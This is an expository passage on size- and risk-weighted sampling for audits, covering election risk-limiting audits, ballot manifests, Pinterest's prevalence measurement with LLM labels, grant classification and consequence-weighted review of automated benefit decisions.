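In *Sequential Audit Sampling with Statistical Guarantees*, Kato and Nakagawa (2026) designed an early-stopping test for auditors. They note that the GAO's manual already defines sequential sampling and says auditors should generally plan any expansion of a statistical sample in advance. Their test checks whether the share of faulty items exceeds a tolerable rate, counting each item equally, and they say it does not cover monetary unit sampling. They use simulation to set two thresholds for each sample size, and the auditor stops when the error rate so far crosses either one.

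The test was replayed on public data, using 1,000 random orders for each population. For 5,627 company records with only four misstatements and a tolerable rate of 1%, the test stopped after 429 records on average. For 6,752 records with a misstatement rate of 1.27%, it needed 913. Early stopping saves the least work when the true rate is close to the tolerable rate.

In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) compared their betting method, ATLAS, with the Shekhar methods on real labelling errors in four datasets. One contains 33,403 species labels from Kenya, where the results affect conservation payments. Two contain image labels, and the fourth contains labels for names in text. Every label counts equally when estimating the error rate, so selection by value gives each label the same chance of being selected. The table gives the median number of expert checks needed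 to estimate that rate to within two percentage points at 95.5% confidence.

| Method | Kenya | CIFAR-10N (images) | ReImageNet (images) | CleanCoNLL (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, guided selection | 603 | 790 | 1,394 | 281 |
| ATLAS, equal chances | 814 | 980 | 1,539 | 293 |
| Shekhar, equal chances, predictions used as a correction | 2,016 | 2,404 | 2,631 | 233 |
| Shekhar, selection by predicted error | over 5,000 | over 5,000 | 1,671 | 1,575 |

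On the text data, the Shekhar correction had the lowest median number of checks but reached the target within 5,000 checks in only three-quarters of runs. ATLAS with guided selection reached it in every run. On the Kenyan data, most of the improvement came from the way ATLAS uses predictions and sets its bets, since ATLAS with equal-chance selection reduced the number of checks from 2,016 to 814. Guided selection reduced it by another 211.

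The last row shows the risk of following predictions too closely. If a model predicts errors in 1% of one group of labels and 50% of another, selecting by predicted error makes a label in the first group 50 times less likely to be checked. An unexpected error in that group then gets a very large weight. ATLAS selects by the prediction's uncertainty, measured by its standard deviation, which reduces the ratio to about 5. It also reserves part of the sample for labels drawn with equal probability.

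Lin and colleagues offer a Bayesian version for reviewers who cannot make as many checks as the full guarantee requires. For a measure of species diversity in the Kenyan data, it needed a median of 250 checks. Its 95.5% interval contained the true value at the stopping point in 96 of 100 runs, but every interval along the way contained it in only 71 runs.

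## Size-weighted samples in elections, online content and grant records

Lin and colleagues counted every species label equally, but in many reviews outside accounting a few items matter far more than the rest. Election officials in California, the image-sharing platform Pinterest and a researcher studying grants to universities have all made those items more likely to be sampled, each using a different substitute for book value.

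### Elections: the largest error a batch could hold

An election audit compares a machine count of votes with a hand count of the paper ballots. Officials store the ballots in batches, such as those cast at one polling place, and the machines usually report a subtotal for each batch. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (Hall, Miratrix and colleagues, 2009) describes four audits from 2008. If the reported outcome was wrong, each audit had at least a 75% chance of leading to a full hand count, which would correct it. The remaining 25%, called the risk limit, corresponds to a financial auditor's risk of incorrect acceptance. The team set the limit this high because they mainly wanted to test the methods.

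In two of the audits, officials drew batches in proportion to the largest error each could hold, where an error is an overstatement of the winner's lead. In Marin County, voters approved Measure B by 19,792 votes. One polling place reported 151 yes votes and 110 no votes from 316 ballots, a lead of 41 for yes. At worst, all 316 ballots were no votes, and the machine had overstated the lead by 41 + 316, or 357 votes. This maximum, called the error bound, takes the place of book value. The taint is the overstatement found by hand divided by the bound. It can't exceed 1.00 because a batch can't contain more votes than ballots. In a ledger, the same limit is an assumption.

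The other audit covered a Santa Cruz County election that John Leopold won by 2,139 votes, with 26,655 ballots cast. The error bounds of all the batches add up to the lead plus the number of ballots, or 28,794 votes. Leopold could have lost only if the machines had overstated his lead by at least 2,139 votes, so the tolerable misstatement is 7.4% of that total.

Officials made 19 draws and evaluated them with the trinomial bound, a simpler relative of the multinomial bound from financial auditing. It sorts the draws into those with no overstatement, those with a taint below a threshold (here 0.047) and those with a larger taint. Let *p*₁ be the share of the total error bound in batches with small taints, and *p*₂ the share in batches with large ones. The test treats every small taint as 0.047 and every large one as 1.00, so a wrong outcome requires

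0.047*p*₁ + *p*₂ ≥ 0.074

Seventeen draws showed no overstatement and two had small taints. The chance of a sample at least this mild is

Σ C(19, *k*) *p*₁ᵏ (1 − *p*₁ − *p*₂)¹⁹⁻ᵏ, for *k* = 0, 1 and 2

This chance is at most about 23% for any values of *p*₁ and *p*₂ that would make the outcome wrong. That is below the 25% limit, so the officials could stop. If they had counted each of the two errors as a wholly wrong batch, the figure would have been about 84% and they would have had to keep counting.

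Selection by error bound reduced the work in both counties:

| | Marin, Measure B | Santa Cruz |
|---|---|---|
| Ballots cast | 121,295 | 26,655 |
| Winning margin, share of valid votes | 19.1% | 9.6% |
| Ballots counted by hand | 3,347 | 7,105 |
| Ballots expected with equal-chance selection | 4,941 | 13,017 |
| Cost of the hand count | $1,723 | $3,248 |

The saving was larger in Santa Cruz because some batches there could contain errors of up to 49% of the margin. Errors in two or three such batches could have reversed the result, and an equal-chance sample would probably have missed those batches.

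Most of the difficulties came from the data. Marin's software could not report subtotals for its decks of postal ballots, so the team had to assume that every vote in a deck was a no vote reported as a yes. For a deck of 248 ballots, this gave a bound of 496 votes. If the software had reported the deck's subtotal and its votes had split like those in the rest of the county, the bound would have been about 290. The inflated bounds were safe but required a larger sample. In Santa Cruz, the hand count included provisional ballots that the reported subtotals had left out. Hall and colleagues could not separate out these ballots, so they treated every difference between the counts as an error.

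In a small batch, as in a small invoice, a minor error can produce a large taint. The largest taint in Santa Cruz, 0.036, came from a one-vote error in a batch of 20 ballots, while a four-vote overstatement in a batch of 448 had a taint of only 0.007. A second wrong vote in the 20-ballot batch would have raised its taint to 0.071, above the threshold, and the audit would have had to expand.

Auditors can use a smaller sample if they assume that errors can affect only part of a batch. New Jersey's audit law lets them assume that at most 20% of the votes in an election district are wrong, and a Massachusetts bill relied on a similar limit of 25%. Hall and colleagues reject this assumption, pointing out that software in Humboldt County, California, dropped an entire batch of 197 ballots and officials didn't notice during the official count. Dopp (2009), in *Checking election outcome accuracy*,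 accepts such a limit, arguing that a cheat who switched every vote in a batch would be caught at once, but would also let candidates choose extra batches that look suspicious. The Humboldt case is a good reason to allow for errors affecting a whole batch, since an accident need not look suspicious to anyone.

### When the batch sizes are wrong

Later audit methods often compare individual ballots instead of whole batches. Stark, one of the statisticians behind the Californian audits, estimated that this would have cut the expected sample for Georgia's 2022 audit from about 103,000 ballot cards to about 1,300.

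To draw one ballot at random, an auditor picks a batch in proportion to the number of ballots in it and then picks a ballot from that batch. This requires a ballot manifest, a list of how many ballots each batch contains. The voting machines report these numbers, but the auditor can't rely on them because the audit is meant to check the machines. Counting every batch by hand would provide independent numbers but takes far longer than the audit itself.

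Wrong batch sizes can mislead an auditor even when the total is right. Suppose a million ballots are split into two equal halves, and candidate A receives 60% of the votes in the first half and 39.5% in the second. A loses with 49.75% overall. If the machines overstate the batch sizes in the first half by 5% and understate those in the second by 5%, the auditor draws too many ballots from the first half. A's expected share of the sample is then 50.3%, however many ballots the auditor draws. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, note that size errors about as large as the winning margin are enough to invalidate a conventional audit.

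Their remedy has four steps:

1. Estimate every batch size without using the machines, for instance by weighing the ballots or measuring the stack.
2. Check that each machine-reported size agrees with the rough estimate. With the settings in their experiments, a batch that passes has a reported size within 10% of the true one.
3. Draw batches in proportion to their reported sizes and count the ballots in them by hand.
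4. Accept the reported sizes if every hand count is close enough.

The last two steps apply Van Heerden's test to ballots instead of guilders. If batches with clearly wrong sizes made up 2% of the reported ballots, 150 draws would miss them all less than 5% of the time. The rough estimates limit how much any missed batches can distort the sample. If 2% of the ballots are in batches whose sizes are wrong by at most 10%, the distortion is about 0.2%, plus any small errors the test tolerates in the other batches. Fuller and colleagues then count the remaining distortion, and the chance that the test fails, against the risk limit.

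The rough estimates are necessary because a sample weighted by reported size, like one weighted by book value, is poor at finding understatement. If a machine reported 100 ballots for a batch of 10,000, the auditor would almost never draw that batch, but weighing it would expose the error.

Fuller and colleagues modelled the time saved for a statewide Californian contest with a 3% margin. Audits that compare each sampled ballot with its machine record would be about 438 times faster, and audits that only tally the sampled ballots would be about 27 times faster. These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly people count, but the saving is plausible because creating the manifest accounts for 95% to 99% of the work in large states at moderate margins. An auditor can therefore use size figures from an untrusted source if an independent estimate limits the error in each figure and the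 auditor can check a few of the sizes exactly.

### Online content: views multiplied by a risk score

Pinterest uses a size-weighted sample to measure prevalence, the share of a day's views that went to content breaking a particular policy. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the system, which has run daily for over a year, in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. A language model labels each sampled item as a violation or not, so no item counts as partly wrong.

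Views are the natural substitute for money. If Pinterest sampled in proportion to views alone, prevalence would simply be the share of sampled items that break the policy, in the same way that the average taint estimates the misstated share of a ledger. But violations are rare, so most labels would go to harmless content. Pinterest therefore multiplies views by a risk score from its existing safety models:

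weight = views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant gives every viewed item some chance of selection. If *C* is an item's views, *p* its chance of selection on one draw and *Y* its label (1 for a violation and 0 otherwise), the estimate is

prevalence = Σ(*CY*/*p*) / Σ(*C*/*p*)

where the sums run over the sampled items. Views appear in both *C* and *p* and cancel, so each item effectively counts in inverse proportion to its risk score.

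For example, suppose a sample contains 100 items with a score of 0.8, of which 20 are violations, and 900 items with a score of 0.1, of which one is a violation. In the sample, 2.1% of items break the policy. Ignoring the small constant, the estimated prevalence is

(20/0.8 + 1/0.1) / (100/0.8 + 900/0.1) = 35 / 9,125 = 0.38%

The single low-risk violation contributes 10 of the 35 in the numerator, as much as eight high-risk violations, because it represents many similar items that were deliberately left out of the sample.

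In production, adding the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times in the three policy areas reported. Pinterest keeps the prevalence confidential, so Dobi and colleagues showed the effect on precision with a simulation of 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations, from which 10,000 could be labeled. Adding the score made the 95% interval about 46% narrower. Squaring the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%, but raising the score to the fourth power made it 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. At the fourth power, an item with a score of 0.8 is 4,096 times as likely to be drawn as an equally viewed item with a score of 0.1, so the few low-scored violations in the sample dominate the estimate.

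A poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When the researchers made the simulated score much less accurate, the interval became 63% wider, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth. Shekhar and colleagues obtained the same protection against bias by dividing by the chance of selection.

Pinterest calculates its interval with the usual survey formula, which often fails when a sample contains only a few errors. Its samples are much larger than an auditor's, typically 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a sample of 50,000 with six times the usual share of violations would contain about 300. Even so, one heavily weighted item can move a day's estimate, so the company also resamples the data to check the interval and sends the most influential violations to human experts.

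### False positives when violations are rare

The interval doesn't account for wrong labels. Let θ be the true prevalence, *r* the share of violations that the labeller catches and *f* the share of harmless content it wrongly flags. The measured prevalence is then

*r*θ + *f*(1 − θ)

Suppose 0.1% of a million views are violating, and the labeller catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless views. It correctly flags 900 of the 1,000 violating views and wrongly flags 999 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Measured prevalence is then 0.19%, almost twice the true figure, and more than half of the flagged views are harmless. A larger sample would reduce the sampling error but not this bias.

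Missed violations distort the estimate less than false alarms do. If the labeller caught only half of the violations, measured prevalence would be 0.15%, still too high. A financial auditor worries more about accepting a forged document as genuine, because that makes the upper limit too low. When violations are rare, however, even a tiny rate of false alarms can matter more, since harmless items vastly outnumber violations.

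When a sample is weighted by risk, anyone who checks the flagged items without reweighting them can miss this problem. Suppose the weighting makes violations ten times as common in a sample of 100,000 as they are among views. With the same labeller, the sample contains about 900 correct flags and 99 false ones, so only about one flag in ten is wrong. But the false flags fall mostly on low-risk items, each of which counts for more in the estimate, so those 99 add slightly more to measured prevalence than the 900 correct ones.

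If *r* and *f* are known, solving the equation for θ removes the error:

θ = (measured prevalence − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In the example, this correction turns 0.19% back into 0.1%. But estimating *f* well enough is difficult. If experts checked 10,000 harmless items, they would expect to find about ten false flags, give or take six. That uncertainty alone would move the corrected prevalence by about 0.07 percentage points in either direction, which is large compared with a true value of 0.1%.

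Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure. As a rule of thumb, it applies the correction when the estimated false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of measured prevalence. It estimates the labeller's error rates from a random part of the same weighted sample, because a convenient set of test items might not match what users see. Human labels are imperfect too. In Pinterest's data for two policy areas, a majority vote of three reviewers scored about three points higher than a single reviewer on a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses.

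### Grant records: dollars again, but no agreed answer

American foundations report the amount and purpose of each grant on their tax returns, but they don't have to state whether the money is for research. *Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) estimated how much went to research at US universities from 2020 to 2024. A rule-based program and three language models each read all 121,070 distinct descriptions of purpose, which covered 799,675 grants worth $126.4 billion. Their totals for research ranged from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion.

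People then checked 651 of the descriptions. Of these, 518 were drawn in proportion to their dollars, within six groups based on how the language models had voted. Another 62 were certainty items, and 71 covered the largest research grants and commitments. Weighting by dollars mattered because many grants share the same wording. The one-word description "Education" accounted for 45,082 grants and $13.9 billion.

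An error is a description that the machine classifies as research and people do not, or the reverse. The weight is the full value of the grants, so an error in either direction cannot exceed it, and the taint always lies between −1 and 1. This avoids the problem accountants have with understatements. An auditor who sampled only the dollars that the machine had classified as research would never find the research it had missed.

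The estimate starts from the machine's total and corrects it using the sample. Suppose one group of descriptions covers $2 billion, of which the machine labels $1.5 billion as research. In 100 draws weighted by dollars, people find eight that the machine wrongly labeled research and two that it wrongly rejected. The net overcount is 6% of $2 billion, or $120 million, so the corrected figure is $1.38 billion. In the real data, this correction brought the totals from eight different sets of machine predictions to between $13.4 billion and $13.8 billion. The main estimate was $13.49 billion, with a 95% interval from $12.8 billion to $14.2 billion.

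That interval is calculated as if the human answers were correct, but the three people who each read all 651 descriptions disagreed on 152 of them (23%). They settled those by discussion, and the main estimate uses the settled answers. Using each person's original answers instead gives estimates of $10.1 billion, $11.3 billion and $14.0 billion. That range of $3.93 billion is 2.7 times the width of the interval. Checking more descriptions would narrow the interval but would not resolve the disagreement over what counts as research.

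The dollar weighting also left 391 descriptions with no chance of selection because they had no positive dollar amount. Like zero balances in a ledger, they don't affect the recorded total, but the sample can't reveal whether any of them should have had an amount. Other descriptions had less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of selection. This makes the sample unreliable for counting descriptions instead of dollars. For example, Koomullil estimated that all three language models disagreed with one of the human readers on 16.8% of descriptions. Leaving out two sampled descriptions, each representing more than 5,500 others, reduces the figure to 4.3%.

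### Choosing what people should read next

Koomullil also tested whether a model could choose better descriptions for people to read than dollar weighting alone. The model used the machine readings and some human labels to predict the probability *f* that people would call a description research. The chance of selecting a description was then proportional to

dollars represented × √(*f*(1 − *f*))

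The second factor is largest when the model is least certain. This approximates the ideal Shekhar and colleagues derived, which is to select items by the likely size of their errors in money.

The test replayed the sampling choices on the 651 descriptions that people had already labelled. With 100 labels, including those used to train the model, the typical error in the total was 42% lower than with dollar-proportional sampling. The size of the gain is uncertain. It was between 9% and 36% when Koomullil used a single reader's answers or the majority answer instead of the settled answers, and it almost disappeared under the setting that most limited how much the model could learn from the labels.

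The greater danger is an overconfident model. As with selection by predicted error on the Kenyan species labels, people will rarely read a description that the model is wrongly sure about, and its weight is enormous when they do. The interval does not allow for the error if the sample misses that description.

Koomullil compared selection rules using one model trained on human labels and another that learned only from agreement among the machines. The table shows typical errors with 100 labels. The model trained on human labels also had a large training set beyond these 100 and was tested on only a third of the descriptions, so the two columns can't be compared with each other.

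| Selection rule | Trained on human labels | Machine agreement only |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | $0.32 billion | $1.31 billion |
| Dollars × uncertainty | $0.16 billion | $2.39 billion |
| Half that rule, half dollars | $0.21 billion | $1.41 billion |
| Half that rule, half equal chances | $0.20 billion | $1.16 billion |

With the trained model, selection by dollars and uncertainty halved the error, and its 95% intervals contained the true total 91% to 95% of the time. With the untrained model, the same rule was much worse than using dollars alone, and its intervals contained the true total as little as 46% of the time at some sample sizes. Mixing in a share of dollar-weighted or equal-chance draws gives every description that has dollars attached a minimum chance of selection. This gave up some of the trained model's gain but prevented most of the untrained model's loss. Koomullil tried only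 equal shares, so the results don't show how small the minimum could safely be.

Skipping the confident cases worked badly even with the trained model. In another test, Koomullil accepted the machine's label wherever it met a statistical rule for safety and had people label a sample drawn only from the remaining descriptions. On average the rule accepted 48% of the dollars, and only 0.2% of those had wrong labels. But the 95% interval contained the true total 91% of the time with a budget of 50 further labels and 47% of the time with a budget of 100. As people read more of the remaining descriptions, the interval narrowed around a total that still included the errors in the accepted labels. A reviewer could estimate those errors only by sampling the accepted descriptions too.

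## Applying the method to automated decisions weighted by consequence

An organisation can use monetary unit sampling to review automated decisions if it can put a figure on how much a mistake in each one could cost. This figure, the consequence weight, replaces book value. For a benefit claim it might be the amount awarded, and for a loan the sum lent. The taint is the share of the weight lost through a wrong decision. If a lender's software approves a £1,000 loan that it should have refused, and the lender recovers only £750, the taint is 0.25.

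| Financial audit | Review of automated decisions |
|---|---|
| Ledger entry | Decision |
| Book value | Consequence weight |
| Misstatement | Loss caused by a wrong decision |
| Taint | Loss divided by consequence weight |
| Tolerable misstatement | Largest total loss the organisation can accept |
| Sampling interval | Total weight divided by number of selections |
| Upper misstatement limit | Upper limit on total loss |
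| Reciprocal population | A separate source that lists people missing from the decision log |

The selection methods and the Stringer bound then work as they do for a ledger.

### What has to be true

A ledger comes with a common unit, a total to check it against and, for most overstatements, a natural ceiling on each error. A log of automated decisions may have none of these, so the organisation has to make sure of five things:

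1. The log includes every decision. A sample can't contain a decision that the system never recorded.
2. Somebody fixes the weights before the review, and the system under review has no part in setting them. Otherwise a system that misjudges a case could also reduce the chance that anyone looks at it.
3. No wrong decision can cost more than its weight. The basic allowance covers unseen errors only on that assumption.
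4. The losses can be added together. Pounds can be added to pounds, but a lost home and a late letter have no total until somebody decides how many letters equal a home.
5. The reviewer can recognise a wrong decision, which usually means seeing the facts of the case as well as the system's account of them.

The EDPS (2025), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, warns that organisations may wrongly assume human overseers will catch every anomaly. Weaker reviewers can greatly increase the share of cases that need review. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of when companies can rely on AI agents, tested 496 policies for passing cases to people. When the assumed success rate of human review fell from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases needing review rose by 23 percentage points, to 76%. At the lower rate, 311 of the policies sent every case to a person.

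An organisation can plant errors to measure how often its reviewers miss them. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends regular tests of this kind, with a record of how accurately and quickly people respond. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, and those errors are as hard to spot as real ones, the organisation should increase a planned 300 reviews to about 375.

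### A benefits system with a million decisions

Suppose a government agency's software decides 1,000,000 benefit claims a year and awards £400 million. The agency uses the amount awarded as the consequence weight. For now, a loss means money paid to people who were not entitled to it, and the agency can tolerate £4 million of that, or 1%. At 95% confidence it needs

3.0 × £400 million / £4 million = 300

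selections, one for every £1.33 million awarded. If reviewers find nothing wrong, the upper limit on the total loss is £4 million.

An error-free sample of 300 decisions drawn with equal chances instead supports the claim that no more than about 1% of decisions, or 10,000, are wrong. Those could be any decisions, including the 10,000 largest awards. If the largest 1% of awards carry 30% of the money, they average £12,000 each, and the errors could involve £120 million. An equal-chance sample of 300 would miss all of those awards about 5% of the time, while a value-weighted sample of the same size would have almost no chance of missing them all.

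The value-weighted sample is a weaker check on the number of people affected. The other 990,000 awards average about £283, so a loss of £4 million could mean 14,000 wrong awards of that size. An agency that wants to limit both the money lost and the number of wrong decisions should draw both samples.

Confidence depends on how many decisions people review, and hardly at all on what share of the total that is. The EDPS checklist suggests sampling decision logs at a set rate, for example 10%. At that rate, this agency would review 100,000 decisions. An office that makes 200 decisions a year would review 20, and even if all 20 were right, up to about 14% of its decisions could be wrong. If the sample size were based on the tolerable loss instead, the agency would review fewer decisions and the office would review more.

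Like the auditor's sample of 60, a sample of 300 leaves no room for errors. If reviewers found that the claimant was not entitled to a quarter of one sampled award, the limit would rise to £4.58 million. If the agency expects about £1 million of loss, the planning formula gives 500 reviews. With that sample, the agency could find one wholly wrong award and still report a limit of £3.8 million.

Actual error rates can be far above 1%. USDA (2026), the US agriculture department, put the payment error rate in the food-aid programme SNAP, where caseworkers make the decisions, at 10.62% for the 2025 financial year, or $10.1 billion. If the hypothetical agency's software had the same error rate, it would misspend about £42 million, and a sample of 300 would typically contain more than thirty errors. The agency would know at once that misspending exceeded £4 million, and a classical estimate of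 the total would then be more useful than an upper limit.

### Refusals and people missing from the log

Weighting by the amount awarded tends to miss awards that are too low, just as weighting by book value tends to miss understated balances. Suppose a claimant is entitled to £12,000 and the software awards £120. The error reduces the chance of review from 0.9% to 0.009%, even though the claimant's loss of £11,880 is 99 times the weight.

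A refusal has a weight of zero, so the sample can't include it. Suppose 200,000 of the million decisions are refusals and 5% of those are wrong, each costing the claimant £1,000. Then 10,000 people have lost £10 million between them, and reviewers could still find nothing wrong in the sample of 300.

The agency might try adding £100 to every weight. This raises the total weight to £500 million and, at the same interval, the sample to 375. But each refusal then has a chance of selection of only

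375 × £100 / £500 million = 0.0075%

The sample would contain about 15 of the 200,000 refusals, and would have about a 47% chance of including none of the wrong ones. The £100 is also too low a measure of what is at stake. A wrong refusal that costs £1,000 has a taint of 10, which the upper limit doesn't allow for.

A separate sample of refusals works better. If the agency draws 300 refusals, each with an equal chance of selection, and reviewers find them all correct, no more than about 1% of all refusals, or 2,000, are wrong.

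The agency can also weight every decision by the most that the household could receive under the benefit rules, which it can work out from the application whatever the software decided. Neither an overpayment nor an underpayment can exceed that maximum, provided no payment exceeds it, which a computer can check for the whole log. If the maximums add up to £1 billion, a £4 million limit requires 750 reviews. About 150 of them would be refusals if the refused households could have received £1,000 each on average. The extra 450 reviews give the agency a limit that covers both overpayments and underpayments.

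SNAP also counts both overpayments and underpayments as errors. In an example from FRAC (2026), an American anti-hunger organisation, a state issues $10 million of benefits. It pays $200,000 to ineligible households, overpays others by $300,000 and underpays others by $100,000. Its error rate is 6%, because the programme adds underpayments to the total instead of subtracting them.

That rate still leaves out wrongful refusals, which the programme measures separately. According to FNS, the part of USDA that runs SNAP, each state reviews two samples a month, one of households that receive benefits and another of cases where it denied, suspended or ended benefits. FNS's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* gives the 2023 error rate for the second group as 44.5%, which includes late or unclear notices and faulty procedures. The decision itself was inaccurate in 17% of cases.

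FRAC (2026) takes a rate above 50% to mean that a state wrongly turned away more than half of eligible people, but the breakdown doesn't support this. Its argument about incentives is stronger. A state that refused every application would have a payment error rate of zero. Under a 2025 federal law, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5% to 15% of their benefit costs, in most cases from October 2027. There is no such charge based on the error rate for refusals. FRAC blames this pressure for falling enrolment, including a 50% drop in Arizona, though the drop alone doesn't show how many of the households no longer enrolled were eligible.

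Reviewers can create the same blind spot when they choose what to read. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the ICO, Britain's privacy regulator, describes employers who used software to score job applicants. Hiring managers often read high-scoring applications closely but rejected low-scoring ones after a glance, or without looking at all. A reviewer who does this will find some bad candidates with high scores, but few good ones with low scores.

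Some people don't appear as errors in any log. FRAC points out that an applicant who can't reach a caseworker for the required interview counts as properly denied. Someone who gives up before applying leaves no record. To find these people, an agency needs an outside list, such as the tax records of low-income households, for the same reason that auditors use reciprocal populations.

### Choosing and protecting the weights

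Whoever sets the weights should base them on information that the system under review can't alter, such as the application form or the rates set by law. They should save the weights before drawing the random start, so that nobody can later reduce the weight of a case they don't want reviewed. In *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, the ICO already asks organisations to document their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerance. That record should also include the weighting formula and the random seed.

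Some weights will be uncertain, and it is safer to round these up. If a weight is too high, the organisation does some unnecessary reviews. If it is too low, the decision is less likely to enter the sample and the loss can exceed the weight. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat takes the opposite approach in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire that rates the risk of automated decision systems in the Canadian government. The Secretariat instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest are more cautious. When an item has no risk score, they can give it the day's median score, which keeps new content in the sample.

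Reviewers should also estimate what was at stake in each decision they examine. If a decision with a weight of £120 actually involved £12,000, the upper limit is unreliable. But a value-weighted sample contains few low-weight decisions, so the organisation also needs a rough independent estimate for every decision. Fuller and colleagues use a similar check for ballots, comparing the weight of each stack with the batch size reported by the machine.

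The harm may also exceed the amount recorded in the log. A family that loses a £1,000 benefit may fall behind with the rent and then lose its home. If such effects could triple the loss, the agency's £4 million limit becomes £12 million. To keep the limit at £4 million, the agency would have to triple the weights and review 900 decisions.

### Money as a measure of harm

Money is a practical weight because most organisations already record it, outsiders can check it, and the unit is not in dispute. Weighting by money still covers small awards, because they enter the sample as a group. Suppose a faulty rule takes £40 from each of 50,000 awards that should be about £320, leaving £280 each and a total loss of £2 million. The affected awards make up 3.5% of the money, so about ten of the 300 selections would fall among them. Once a reviewer recognises the fault, the agency can search the log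 for everyone it affected. The PCAOB similarly expects auditors to consider the nature and cause of an error as well as its amount.

The main objection to weighting decisions by money is that the same sum matters more to some people than to others. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, notes that SNAP's payment error rate for 2024 ignored errors of $56 or less. A household underpaid by $50 a month would lose $600 in a year, and none of it would count toward that rate.

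An agency could instead weight each decision by the amount at stake as a share of the household's monthly income. For example, one decision might involve £200 for a household with an income of £800, and another £1,000 for a household with an income of £10,000. The second is five times as likely to enter the sample if decisions are weighted by money, but the first is 2.5 times as likely if they are weighted by share of income. The upper limit would then be in months of income lost, which is a reasonable measure of hardship. But this weighting requires accurate income records, and the finance ministry couldn't use the result to see how much public money the agency had misspent.

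A limit on the total can also hide heavy losses in a small group. If recipients with a particular disability receive 2% of the £400 million, only about six of the 300 selections would come from their awards. Even if all six were correct, up to 39% of the money paid to the group could be wrong. An agency that owes a particular duty to the group should sample it separately.

Consequence weights are suitable for allocating a limited number of reviews, but they can't determine who is entitled to a legal safeguard. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decisions, notes that a decision with little effect on most people can significantly affect someone at risk, such as a child. Under this guidance, an organisation should apply the legal safeguards to every decision unless it is confident that it can identify the people at risk.

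### Putting different harms on one scale

Many decisions put more than money at risk, and the different risks can be combined into a single score. The Canadian questionnaire does this for whole systems. Its questions cover rights, health, economic interests and the environment, among other things, and the total points determine which of four impact levels a system gets. The level determines how far people must be involved in the decisions, among other requirements.

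The score depends heavily on how many points each subject can earn. The impact questions carry up to 52 of the 169 points, and the data questions up to 55. A system with the maximum for impact, the maximum of 8 for the type of decision and no other points would score 36%, which is only level II, "moderate impact". Few real systems would have such lopsided answers, but the example shows how a total can understate one severe harm. The score also applies to the whole system, so an agency can't use it to choose which of a million claims to review.

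There is still a good argument for a common scale, because an organisation that can carry out only 300 reviews has to divide them somehow. If it declines to rank harms and gives every decision an equal chance of selection, it gives a £10 late charge the same weight as an eviction notice. Published weights at least let people see the choice and object to it.

One objection to weighting different harms on a single scale is that the exchange rate between them determines how many wrongful decisions the organisation will accept. Suppose a wrongful eviction notice counts as 100 points, a wrongful £10 charge counts as 1, and the tolerable loss is 10,000 points. The organisation would then accept up to 100 wrongful eviction notices. At 500 points each, it would accept up to 20. Auditors cannot use sampling theory to determine the correct figure, and people who regard a home as a right may reject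 any figure.

The organisation could avoid a disputed conversion between money and homes by setting separate tolerable losses for money, housing and safety, each with its own weights and sample. If each tolerable loss is 1% of the total weight, three samples need 900 reviews instead of 300. At 95% confidence each, the chance that all three upper limits cover the true losses is at least 85%. To raise this to at least 95%, the organisation would need about 98.3% confidence in each, or 410 reviews per sample and 1,230 in all. That is little extra work for an agency that makes a million decisions.

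A separate limit still allows some wrong evictions. If an organisation can't accept any cases of a harm, people should check every decision that could cause it. The PCAOB has auditors individually examine any item for which they can't justify the sampling risk. In its checklist, the EDPS recommends that more than one person independently check decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights.

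### Limiting, finding and preventing harm

The agency's £4 million limit still allows serious individual errors. For example, 333 awards of £12,000 could be wholly wrong without exceeding it, and each award of that size has only a 0.9% chance of review. To find every error among the 10,000 largest awards, people would have to check them all. Keeping the same tolerable loss for the remaining £280 million would require another 210 selections, making 10,210 reviews instead of 300.

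Targeted review can find more errors than random review of the same number of decisions. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tested a measure of bias in individual decisions about job applicants. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the highest measured bias found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% for a random 5%. An employer who reviewed only the top 5% would miss the other 45%, and would need a random sample of the remaining decisions to estimate how many had been missed.

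Preventing a loss requires a check before the decision takes effect. In some US states, experienced staff recheck selected SNAP cases before the state pays benefits. Chohlas-Wood simulated two ways to target those checks: a statistical model that ranks cases by risk, and an AI tool that flags specific discrepancies in the case file. Under the main assumptions, using the risk ranking alone cost about seven times as much as using both.

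Much of that advantage follows from the assumptions. In the simulation, 80% of flags point to real errors, checking a flag takes five minutes, and staff correct 80% of the real errors, which works out to nearly eight corrections an hour. An unflagged check takes ten minutes for each part of a case and succeeds half the time, so staff could correct at most three parts an hour even if every part contained an error. The methods ranked the same when Chohlas-Wood varied these figures widely, but AI's ability to find such errors in real case files is still largely unproven. AI also can't flag a job that the applicant never mentioned, because the file contains no trace of it.

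*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for deciding which items to check. Let *q* be the probability that the software is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong, *c* the cost of a review and *r* the chance that an error remains after review. Review has the lower expected cost when

*q* < 1 − *r* − *c* / *L*

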